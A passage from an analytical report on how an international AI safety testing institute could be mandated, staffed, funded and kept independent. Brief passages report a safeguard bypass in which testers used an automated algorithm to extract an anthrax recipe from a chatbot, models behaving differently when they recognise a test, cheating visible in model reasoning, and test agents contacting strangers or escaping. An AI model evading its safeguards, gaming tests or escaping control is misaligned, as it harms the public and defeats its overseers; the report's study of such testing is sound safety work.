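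The institute's biggest difficulty would be getting access to models. A researcher who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could copy the model. Even a researcher who can only send it questions could use the answers to train an imitation. This would worry developers, whose models are their most valuable asset, and governments, which would not want dangerous models to spread. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing sensitive information between teams, and controlling what each researcher can do with a model.

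They also point out that different kinds of research need different access to models. Researchers can develop many tests by sending questions to a model over the internet, as customers do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, requires a model's weights, but those of an older model may be enough.

A joint institute could study fairly recent models without asking any developer for access, because open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks. But it would need pre-deployment access to tell Pakistan's central bank whether a model due out next month could break into the country's banks. The US government temporarily blocked such access for Britain in 2026.

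A joint project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Ho and colleagues worry about this because people may do better safety research alongside developers, and because companies need safety researchers to keep their own products safe. They suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. Companies would then lose fewer researchers, but a tester also employed by a company would be less independent, and independence is one of the main reasons to have the institute.

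CERN shows that countries can share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone, and that scientists from rival countries can work together on it. The same approach would work for computing power. But CERN owns its accelerator and uses it to study particles that nobody owns. An AI institute would need to study models that belong to private companies, which could withdraw them or replace them with better ones within months. CERN's discoveries also seldom give one country an immediate advantage over another, whereas a new way to get round a model's safeguards could help an attacker the same day.

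Ho and colleagues consider the Safety Project and the scientific commission an obvious pair. Combining them would suit an institute with many member countries that have no testers, because its researchers could run their own tests and also explain everyone else's results to members.

### Setting standards

Standards bodies set rules on matters such as how to test a model or what to do after an accident. These rules are usually voluntary, but a government can make them binding by referring to them in a law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways national institutes could contribute to such standards.

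| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the countries that signed the Seoul statement, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Existing global standards bodies, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

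These ratings are judgements. They reflect the difficulty that the people who can write a good standard quickly come from a few rich countries, and other countries may see no reason to accept what they write. The three routes can work together. For example, a small group could write a standard for testing models and then submit it to the global bodies.

At the global level, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes AI standards. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and had published 31 standards on AI. It typically revises a standard every five years, although it can do so sooner. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, the slower pace that the UN's scientific panel cites, it would grow about 380-fold (2^(60/7)) in five years. A standard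 that set a fixed limit on abilities would be useless long before its next revision, though agreed definitions might last.

Agreement between the US and China depends on keeping the subject technical. Maas and Villalobos cite research which found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The two countries are therefore more likely to agree on how quickly a company should report a dangerous failure than on what political content a model may generate.

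The small-group route has become harder since 2024. It was based on the assumption that the Seoul signatories had similar values and could agree on safety thresholds, but the American institute now has instructions to oppose foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The Network's guidance on test methods fits this route, but it doesn't set a threshold.

### Certifying countries

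*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Each country would regulate its own companies, and trade rules would give countries a reason to take part.

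Suppose two countries, Norvia and Costava, both have AI companies. Norvia requires licences for training a large model, for the company that trains it and for the data centre used. The organisation's auditors read Norvia's laws, find that its regulator has the skill and staff to enforce them, and certify the country without testing any models. Costava has no such laws, so it isn't certified.

A Costavan company then develops software for reading hospital scans. Norvia bans imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, so its hospitals can't buy the software. Norvia also stops selling specialised AI chips to Costava. The company now has a reason to ask its own government for regulation. If Costava can't afford a regulator, the organisation can monitor companies on its behalf, while Costava remains responsible for any penalties.

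The more trade is at stake, the better this works. If meeting the standards would cost the company £20 million and it could earn £5 million in each certified country, it would lose money by complying with three certified countries but make money with five. The first members would therefore need large markets, or Costava could ignore them.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that enforce the trade bans. A country would then lose its own certificate if it made an exception for a friendly country. Punishing a rule-breaker takes political courage under most agreements, but this condition would make leniency the harder choice. The weakness is that a country with a large market could leave, and others might follow because they would rather relax their bans than lose its trade.

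Border controls also do little to keep out software. A Norvian hospital could use a Costavan model over the internet, or a Norvian company could build one into its product without telling anyone. Customs officers can't detect this, though Norvia could punish the companies it caught.

This approach reduces the risk of leaks, because each country's own regulator examines its companies and the organisation sees only how well the regulator works. Some risk remains. For instance, to limit the computing power used in training, the organisation would need to know how much the best current methods can achieve with a given amount. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining the secret behind it, but rivals might well suspect that the standard was meant to hold them back.

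ICAO provides the best precedent for certification. It audits how well countries oversee aviation and publishes the results, but it can't ground an airline. The US can bar a country's airlines if the country fails to meet ICAO's standards, and the EU and China have related policies. Trager and colleagues observe that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Flying became much safer under the system, but better aircraft must also have contributed.

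Aviation's approach of auditing countries and using market access as pressure also applies to AI. Its ability to stop foreign products at the border applies only partly, because a model, unlike an aircraft, doesn't have to land anywhere. AI also lacks aviation's agreement about what safety means. Regulators know a great deal about what makes an aircraft airworthy, but AISI has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe.

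Certification would also give a country little information about a particular model. It might assure Pakistan that another country regulated its developers properly, but it wouldn't show Pakistan's central bank whether those developers' next model could attack Pakistani banks. The organisation or a national regulator would have to share its test results for the bank to learn that, and the scheme does not require this.

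### Verifying promises and restricting development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty that would halt the development of a model if testers found its risks unacceptable. They call the treaty conditional because it would not ban large models outright.

The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that set this limit anywhere from 10²¹ operations (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) to 10²⁵. An AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²¹ in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁵ in 100 days would take about 2,900 such chips. The lowest limit could therefore affect someone with a single chip, while the highest would affect only organisations with a large data centre.

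Scholefield and colleagues would have the AI safety institutes set the computation limit, revise it, and decide how to calculate it. Revision matters because training methods improve. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a new method needs only a tenth of the computation, a developer can build the same model with 10²⁴ and avoid the rules. Researchers disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training, which can also make a model more capable.

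Above the limit, the treaty would require three kinds of audit:

- **The model.** Safety institutes or other public bodies would test it at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings.
- **Security.** Accredited private auditors could check whether the developer protects the model from thieves.
- **Governance.** Private auditors could also check how the developer manages risks and whether its staff take safety seriously.

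Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used. Governments would look for hidden projects by tracking AI chip sales, examining customs and financial records, and watching for data centres from the air or through their electricity use. Scholefield and colleagues also want inspections, and suggest that an international institution might carry them out to reduce suspicion between countries. They consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible verification method, and monitoring devices built into chips the least feasible.

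The treaty would require the institutes to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, but their tests can't provide complete confidence. Scholefield and colleagues note one researcher's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer difficult questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. The institutes would have to decide how to act on such results, and a wrong decision in either direction could be very damaging.

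It is also unclear how independent the decision would be. The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed proposal makes governments responsible for enforcing a pause. The American institute might have to tell the US government to stop a leading American company, and the government could refuse or change the institute's leadership. Other members might not be able to check the result, because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues accept that institutes would probably have to recognise each other's tests. Governments would then be judging their own companies again, and avoiding that was one of the main reasons for wanting an international institute.

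A joint institute could run these tests instead, but it would need access to the most sensitive models in both the US and China. The treaty would need both countries as members, and Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have it cover military models too. Neither government is likely to open its military AI to inspectors who might include the other's citizens.

Some proposals go further and would allow only one international laboratory to train models above a second, higher limit. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for such a laboratory. That seems wise for safety, since a model owned by several governments can still be dangerous, but it also removes a benefit that might persuade countries to join.

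Proposals often compare AI with nuclear technology. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use, and Maas and Villalobos found many proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The comparison is useful because both technologies depend on physical supplies. Inspectors can track AI chips, which come from a small number of manufacturers, somewhat as they track nuclear material. Outside inspections can also be more convincing than a country's own assurances. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared them to lift inspections, where people would trust a certificate less if the building's owner had signed it.

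But a trained model, unlike uranium, can be stolen by copying it, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Inspectors could count every chip in a country and still miss a stolen model. The politics differ even more. Inspections under the main nuclear treaty check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promises, and the countries with such weapons share an interest in keeping others from getting them. Inspections of frontier AI would matter most in the US and China, the two leading countries. If the institute reported one of them to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can report countries that break its rules, the accused country could veto any action.

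### Why more power makes a body harder to join

A body that can do more about dangerous AI usually needs more information, which governments and companies are less willing to share. Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring. At the lowest, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the middle, outsiders check national rules and sometimes their enforcement, as in aviation. At the highest, inspectors visit data centres. Agreement is harder to reach at each higher level, because inspections that reveal cheating can also reveal secrets. A government may fear that its rivals will learn from the inspectors while hiding their own projects.

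Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification were hard for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. Both treaties exist, so countries can agree to give up a weapon without agreeing on how to verify compliance. An AI treaty without verification might be easier to sign, but each member would have to trust the others to comply.

A more powerful institute doesn't always need more access to models. The Safety Project would have no power over anyone but might need a model's weights, while a certifying body could seriously damage a country's trade without seeing any models. Certification avoids some of the fears about secrecy, but countries would be expected to pass laws that meet an outside standard and to stop trading with countries that don't. A government that opposes foreign regulation may find this no easier to accept than inspections.

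One way round the problem, which Trager and colleagues recommend, is for a few countries to begin while others continue to negotiate, and to admit more members over time. Countries that trust each other can share secrets and agree quickly. But countries left out at the start may not want to accept rules that others have written, a risk Ho and colleagues also see. China, which is not a member of the Network, has since promoted an organisation of its own.

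An institute could also begin with weak obligations and strengthen them later. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a framework convention, a broad treaty to which members add more detailed agreements, as countries did with climate change. The institute's founders could first agree to share test results, then negotiate access to models, and postpone restrictions until governments trusted the tests. This would help the institute get started, but the later agreements might never come. A government worried about dangerous models within a few years might also think this too slow.

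### Which parts of the proposals now exist

Of the proposed mandates, governments have made the most progress in implementing the weakest. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel now do much of what Suleyman and colleagues proposed, although neither is known to receive detailed confidential information from companies.

Joint research has advanced less. The Network's members have tested models together and published guidance on methods, but they have no shared laboratory with its own computing power, as the Safety Project would have had. This is notable because such a laboratory would mainly need money and an agreement with at least one leading developer, and would need no authority over any country or company. Even without that agreement, it could begin with open-weight models.

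No international body certifies countries' AI regulation. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the trade pressure that Trager and colleagues wanted, since the Commission can order a model off the European market. But the EU does this alone, under its own rules, and it judges companies and their models rather than countries.

Some laws also set thresholds for computing power, but they don't include the power to stop a developer, which the proposed treaty would add. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. In the US, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. No existing treaty lets safety institutes set such a limit or have a model's development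 paused.

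## Staff, money and computing power

A scientific panel can borrow most of its experts from universities, but an institute that tests models must employ people whom AI companies also want. Britain's AISI has managed this better than the American centre or the EU AI Office. An international institute would face the same competition, and hiring would be harder still because governments care about the nationality of its staff.

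### The jobs behind one test

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their plain requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions. Eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

Evaluation engineers build tools like that algorithm and the simulated networks for cyber tests. They also read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. This can reveal cheating, and the American think tank IFP points out that it can also show that a model failed only because the question was faulty.

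Engineers usually can't tell whether a recipe for anthrax would work, so safety testing also needs biologists, who can judge the recipe and know which steps a beginner would get wrong. It needs cyber-security specialists to make the same kind of judgement about attacks on networks. IFP expects the American centre to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with other government departments that already employ such experts. An international institute would have to ask its member states for experts, and some states would not want to explain to foreigners what makes a weapon work.

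Safety researchers study why a model got its score, for instance whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test. Security staff protect models and results from theft, and they could also watch AI agents during a test, which nobody was doing when AISI's agents contacted strangers in July 2026. Lawyers negotiate the terms on which a developer shares a model. Diplomats would keep member governments informed and ask them for money, experts and help with access.

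The mix of staff an institute needs depends on its mandate. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, but also for paralegals, operations staff who follow up on missed deadlines, and lawyers with experience of investigations or compliance work. The AI Office needs the legal and operations staff because it can fine companies. An institute without that power could spend more of its money on testers.

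### What three existing bodies have

| | UK: AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | About a dozen (October 2024) | More than 140 (2026) |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Pay | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job adverts, with little tax |

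The British figures come partly from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which reports that about 90 of AISI's 250 staff were technical. AISI now puts its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The industry group techUK, which had asked for an increase, welcomed this one in *Budget Bytes*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by about 36% if spread over five.

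The American centre has changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A letter to congressional budget-writers, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), shows that the $10 million was part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. IFP also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings its estimate of the centre's funding to about $15 million a year.

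IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a basic version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If passed, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

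The headcount of about a dozen comes from Araujo and colleagues and may be well out of date. People have since left the centre, including two directors in 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, and a small body can lose much of its experience through such departures.

The EU AI Office's 140 staff include lawyers and policy staff. Citing an official reply to the European Parliament, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 people work in its AI safety unit, most of them technical. Later press counts were slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, a few days before the EU's enforcement powers began.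 In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

The Commission plans to hire about 40 people in 2027 if the budget allows. It will divide them between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together had 71 staff in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even if all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have about half the staff Touzet recommends.

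The gap in computing power is even wider. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. One of the newest is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. AISI's parent department, DSIT, lists the launch of Isambard-AI among its achievements for 2025–26. The American centre could not buy anything similar with $10 million a year. The AI Office could use the EU's public supercomputers, but it would have to share them with other users.

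### Competing with AI companies

Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. A million dollars is about five times AISI's normal maximum salary and eight times the top of the range in the EU adverts, a gap that no public institute can close.

AISI recruits good people anyway. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its teams, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Part of the attraction may be that AISI's testers can examine models from several rival companies, which an employee of one company can't normally do. An international institute would lose this advantage if developers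 or governments refused it access.

Slow hiring needlessly drives candidates away. Recruitment at the EU AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the 2027 posts closed on 8 September 2026, so even the first people to start will have waited almost four months.

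The office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He presumably knows how to get things done inside the Commission, which matters for enforcement, but he will depend on his staff for technical judgement.

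AISI's founders gave it more freedom. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way. An international institute that copied the Commission's pay scales and procedures would probably lose people to its own members' institutes.

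### Permanent posts, fixed terms and borrowed staff

Permanent staff remember why an earlier test failed and which developer was slow to answer questions. They also have a reason to care about the institute's reputation in ten years. But AI changes quickly, and a permanent employee whose skills are out of date is hard to replace.

Fixed terms bring in newer skills. The AI Office's new contract staff will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. But it is a lot to ask someone to move to Brussels for a one-year contract, especially if a company offers them a secure job at home.

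Short terms also leave more posts vacant. Suppose an institute has 200 posts, each employee stays for three years, and finding a replacement takes six months. Each post is then vacant for six months out of every three and a half years, so about 29 posts are vacant at any time (200 × 0.5 ÷ 3.5). If employees stay for six years, about 15 are vacant.

In a secondment, a national institute or university lends an employee and often keeps paying them. The employee arrives with recent experience and takes new skills home, which would help countries trying to build their own testing teams. The main weakness is divided loyalty, because the home employer decides on the employee's next promotion and can recall them during a dispute. The American centre can borrow staff in similar ways, but IFP considers such loans a stopgap. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers experts guest researcher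 arrangements.

Contractors can supply rare expertise within weeks, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave. The institute also has to check their work. For example, an outside partner built the cyber tests behind Anthropic's four accidents. Grants to outside researchers are less risky because the institute doesn't rely on them for urgent test results. AISI says its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026.

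The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel rely largely on outside experts, supported by small secretariats. AISI provides the report's secretariat. Many of the experts have their main jobs elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a professor in Montreal, and Maria Ressa runs a news company in the Philippines. Relying on outside experts keeps costs down and brings in people who could not be hired full-time. It would not work for a testing institute, because someone with another full-time job can't spend weeks building a test or be on call when an AI agent escapes from one.

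CERN combines these approaches on a large scale. Its roughly 2,500 staff build and run its machines, and more than 12,000 visiting scientists use them. The visitors' own universities and laboratories pay most of their salaries. An AI institute could similarly employ a permanent team to run its computers and maintain its tests, and invite visitors for particular projects. CERN can admit thousands of visitors fairly easily because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An institute that held methods for defeating a model's safeguards would have to be much more selective.

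### Shares and former employers

Many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was nearing a $900 billion valuation by May 2026. A $10,000 stake from the start of 2023 could have grown to as much as $2.25 million, but the actual figure would be lower because new investors reduce the share that earlier ones own.

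An institute could require all its staff to sell any shares in AI developers, but some could not comply, because employees of private companies can often sell only when the company allows it. A strict rule might therefore exclude an engineer who had just left a developer. Under a looser rule, that engineer might test a product whose success could make them rich. If the institute had enough other testers, a reasonable compromise would be to let such staff keep their shares but not test that company's models.

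Staff members' past and future employers create a similar problem. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Araujo and colleagues mention critics who fear that close ties to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. But companies don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models, so colleagues who have worked on such training are especially useful, and an institute that refused to hire them would understand less about the models it tests.

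Testers may be influenced more by the job they want next than by the one they left. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it. A waiting period before testers could join developers would reduce this risk, but it would put off recruits who already accept a large pay cut, unless the institute paid them while they waited. The AI Office's new staff will have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. An international institute would need its own rules, because its staff would otherwise follow the different rules of their home countries.

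### Nationality, clearance and travel

Member states usually expect an international body to employ some of their citizens. The Commission recruits only EU citizens for the AI Office, so Davies could not work there unless he also had an EU passport. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that a formal rule requires balance among the 27 nationalities, but he sees political pressure for it. A European Commission vacancy notice (2026) names 14 member states, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, in a passage on nationality, but it reserves no posts.

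This pressure has slowed hiring at the AI Office, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the supply of European AI talent is very small. A global institute could recruit from many more people, but would also have to satisfy more governments. With 100 member states and 200 posts, each state could expect only two. A country without trained testers might fill its posts with officials, and one with hundreds would question why it could send only two.

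The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sensibly puts competence and integrity first in hiring, followed by geographical breadth and members' contributions. An AI institute could do the same and run a separate training programme for countries without testers, to be fair to them without weakening its testing teams.

Security clearance is harder to share. Governments investigate people before letting them see secrets, but one government may not trust another's investigation. The process is slow even within one country. In September 2026 about 250 prospective recruits to the American cyber-security agency CISA were waiting for clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. An institute with staff from 40 countries might never get everyone cleared for the same material. It could leave the most secret weapons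 tests to national laboratories and receive only their conclusions, but other members would have to take these on trust.

The host country could also refuse visas. A treaty or an agreement with the host would have to guarantee entry to staff from every member state, including those in conflict with the host. Even then, staff might be denied access to the models. A citizens-only rule like the American directive of June 2026 would exclude British and Kenyan testers along with Chinese ones.

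The strongest objection to such restrictions is that an institute that excluded Chinese scientists would not be global in practice. It would lose people who know Chinese models well, and Beijing would have little reason to give it access to those models. Two Chinese experts sit on the UN panel, but that doesn't show that Washington would let them examine an unreleased American model.

The objection is stronger against a ban on employment than against limits on particular tasks. Chinese and American scientists could design tests together and try them on open-weight models, which both sides can already download. Staff from other countries could then run the tests on each side's unreleased models. This would require a few dozen highly skilled people whom both governments trust, and they may be hard to find.

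IAEA inspections already allow for this kind of distrust. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state can reject an inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board can consider the matter. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors and did not reinstate them despite the agency's protests. Such refusals would hurt an AI institute more, because nuclear inspectors follow established procedures that others can learn, while drawing out a model's full abilities still depends heavily on individual skill.

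By contrast, when CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, it let Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere continue. A rule based on employers would let an AI institute keep, for example, a Chinese researcher from a university in Singapore. But it would not satisfy a government that restricts access to models by citizenship, as the US did in 2026.

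### A rough budget for 200 people

The illustrative budget below uses IFP's assumptions for the American centre and adds one for the costs of working internationally. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It applies the resulting figure to all staff, which is too high for most administrators and too low for senior engineers.

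| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people at $350,000 each | $70.0 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $7.0 million |
| Contractors and grants | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $7.7 million |
| Computing power | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $6.2 million |
| International costs | $50,000 each for 120 people who move country, plus $4 million for translation, travel and a secure site | $10.0 million |
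| Total | | $100.9 million |

The 200 staff might include 60 evaluation engineers, 30 safety researchers, 20 biologists and other specialists, 20 security staff, 30 lawyers and diplomats, and 40 people in management and operations. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, but according to AISI's figures, only 36% of its staff were technical in 2025. An international body would probably be closer to AISI's ratio, because dealing with many governments takes time.

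The $101 million total may be too high. AISI's £66 million a year comes to about $355,000 for each of its 250 staff, with all costs included. At that rate, 200 people would cost about $71 million. However, AISI probably saves a good deal of money through its priority access to public supercomputers.

Computing power is the least certain item. Suppose the institute tests 30 models a year on two simulated networks, with ten attempts per network, and lets each model use 100 million tokens per attempt, as AISI did. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 600 attempts would cost $600,000. With ten times as many tokens per attempt, they would cost $6 million, almost the whole computing budget. Research on open-weight models would also need chips. Renting 1,000 chips for a year at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $22 million.

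Developers could let the institute use their models for free. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a separate British laboratory for AI and biological security. Such gifts would be risky for a testing institute because a company could reduce them after an unwelcome result.

Matching company pay would cost more than any of this. If the 110 engineers, researchers and specialists earned $1 million each instead of $195,200, salaries alone would rise by about $89 million, and the total would be close to $190 million. If the Network's ten members split the original budget equally, each would pay about $10 million. That is a lot for Kenya, but no more than the United States already spends on its own centre.

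## Independence, openness and a role for the public

An institute with 200 well-paid experts could still end up serving companies or governments instead of the public. Its founders could reduce that risk through rules in the founding agreement. The table lists the eight expectations that emerged from the surveys and citizens' panels, with a rule that would meet each one, the rule's main drawback and the evidence so far.

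| Expectation | Rule that would meet it | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts test powerful AI | A director with a single fixed term, chosen from a shortlist that scientists draw up | A poor director is hard to remove | The American centre, which has no such rule, lost two directors in 2026 |
| Safety comes before innovation | A founding agreement that limits the institute to safety work | States that mainly want help with using AI gain less from joining | New governments redirected the British and American institutes within two years; a treaty is harder to change |
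| AI companies are not in charge | Companies may advise, but not vote, appoint staff or decide what they pay | Less free computing power | Untested |
| Oversight has some force | A public register of developers that refuse access, whose models members' ministries agree not to buy | Ministries may go without the best models | Untested; the EU's stronger legal powers date only from August 2026 |
| Many countries take part | Council seats for every region, two-thirds majorities and a training fund | Slower decisions and more leaks | The nuclear and aviation agencies work with councils of about 35 states |
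| AI and its makers are open | Publication by default, with a fixed delay for dangerous details | Some help to attackers, and warier developers | The British institute publishes many results; the American one reportedly had orders to stop |
| Citizens have a continuing role | A standing panel that chooses some tests and receives written replies | Perhaps $1 million a year | A consultation in British schools changed government standards; no testing institute is known to have such a panel |
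| Present harms count too | A reserved share of tests for fraud, privacy and similar problems | Fewer tests for catastrophic dangers | These harms are harder to measure than hacking |

### Choosing and dismissing the director

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the American testing centre. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns lasted four days and that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility towards his former employer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported instead that the department selected someone else while Burns was still joining. That person, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to MeriTalk, the director of NIST was to take over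 as acting head.

Even if the milder version is true, the department replaced the head of a testing body within days and gave no reason outsiders could check. A developer in dispute with the government would have grounds to doubt the centre's next report on its models, and so would a foreign government that relied on the report.

An international institute could make this much harder. Its member states could choose the director from a scientists' shortlist for a single term of, say, six years. Dismissal could require misconduct or incapacity, a two-thirds vote and published reasons. A director who can't serve again has less reason to please member governments. But the members couldn't remove an honest director who was bad at the job until the term ended, and the single-term limit wouldn't help much if the director hoped for a post in their own government afterwards.

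### Votes and contributions

If votes were proportional to contributions, a state that paid 40% of the budget could block every decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Giving each state one vote would prevent this, but the largest contributors might refuse to pay so much. One compromise is to link votes to contributions and cap both at 15%. The two largest contributors would then have at most 30% of the votes, too few to block a decision, though three could do so.

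The cap would also limit the damage if a member left. If a member paying 40% of the illustrative $101 million budget left, the institute would lose about $40 million, more than half of what it would spend on staff. With a member paying 15%, the loss would be about $15 million, which a reserve fund could cover for a year while the other members adjusted. However, the cap would require at least seven paying members, several of them rich.

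### Company money and capture

Capture is when an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees. It can happen without bribery, even when everyone involved sincerely believes they are acting properly. Suppose a developer lets the institute use its models for free, which saves $6 million a year, nearly the whole computing budget in the earlier example. The testers find a serious weakness and publish it. The next year, the developer says its customers need the capacity and halves the free allowance. The director now knows roughly what a critical report costs the institute. When the testers find another weakness, the director asks them to check it once more, then to soften the summary, and the report comes out after the model's release.

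Paying the ordinary price for computing power, or using public supercomputers, would remove this particular pressure for about 6% of the budget, which seems worth the money. If governments want the industry to contribute, they could collect a levy from all developers under a fixed formula and pass it on to the institute. No developer could then reduce its payment after an unwelcome report, although the industry might still lobby for a lower rate.

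Companies might also gain influence by choosing who runs the body. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan by the three companies for their own oversight body, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The companies themselves had approached possible chief executives, including two former White House officials, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, which relayed a report by The Information. The planned body would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards, but the companies had not decided whether it would test models itself.

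A good chief executive might make the planned body useful, but would owe the job to the companies whose promises it was checking, which many survey respondents wanted to avoid. The comparison with FINRA also leaves out an important safeguard, which is that FINRA answers to a federal regulator. The planned body would operate outside government control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that whether a FINRA-style regulator succeeds would depend on its design, and whether it answers to a government regulator is probably the most important design choice.

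However it was funded, an institute would still depend on developers for access to models. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, points out that a few companies control much of the computing power, expertise and access, so governments may come to rely on the companies they regulate for the evidence needed to do so. A public register would help a little by listing which models the institute had tested before release, how long it had to test them, and what the developer had refused. The British government declines to give such details, perhaps because companies cooperate more readily in private. A register would make refusals embarrassing, but it could also lead a nervous developer to stop cooperating altogether.

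### What to publish, and when

Suppose testers find a way round a model's safeguards and get it to explain how to make a weapon. They could report this in three ways.

| | What outsiders would see | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
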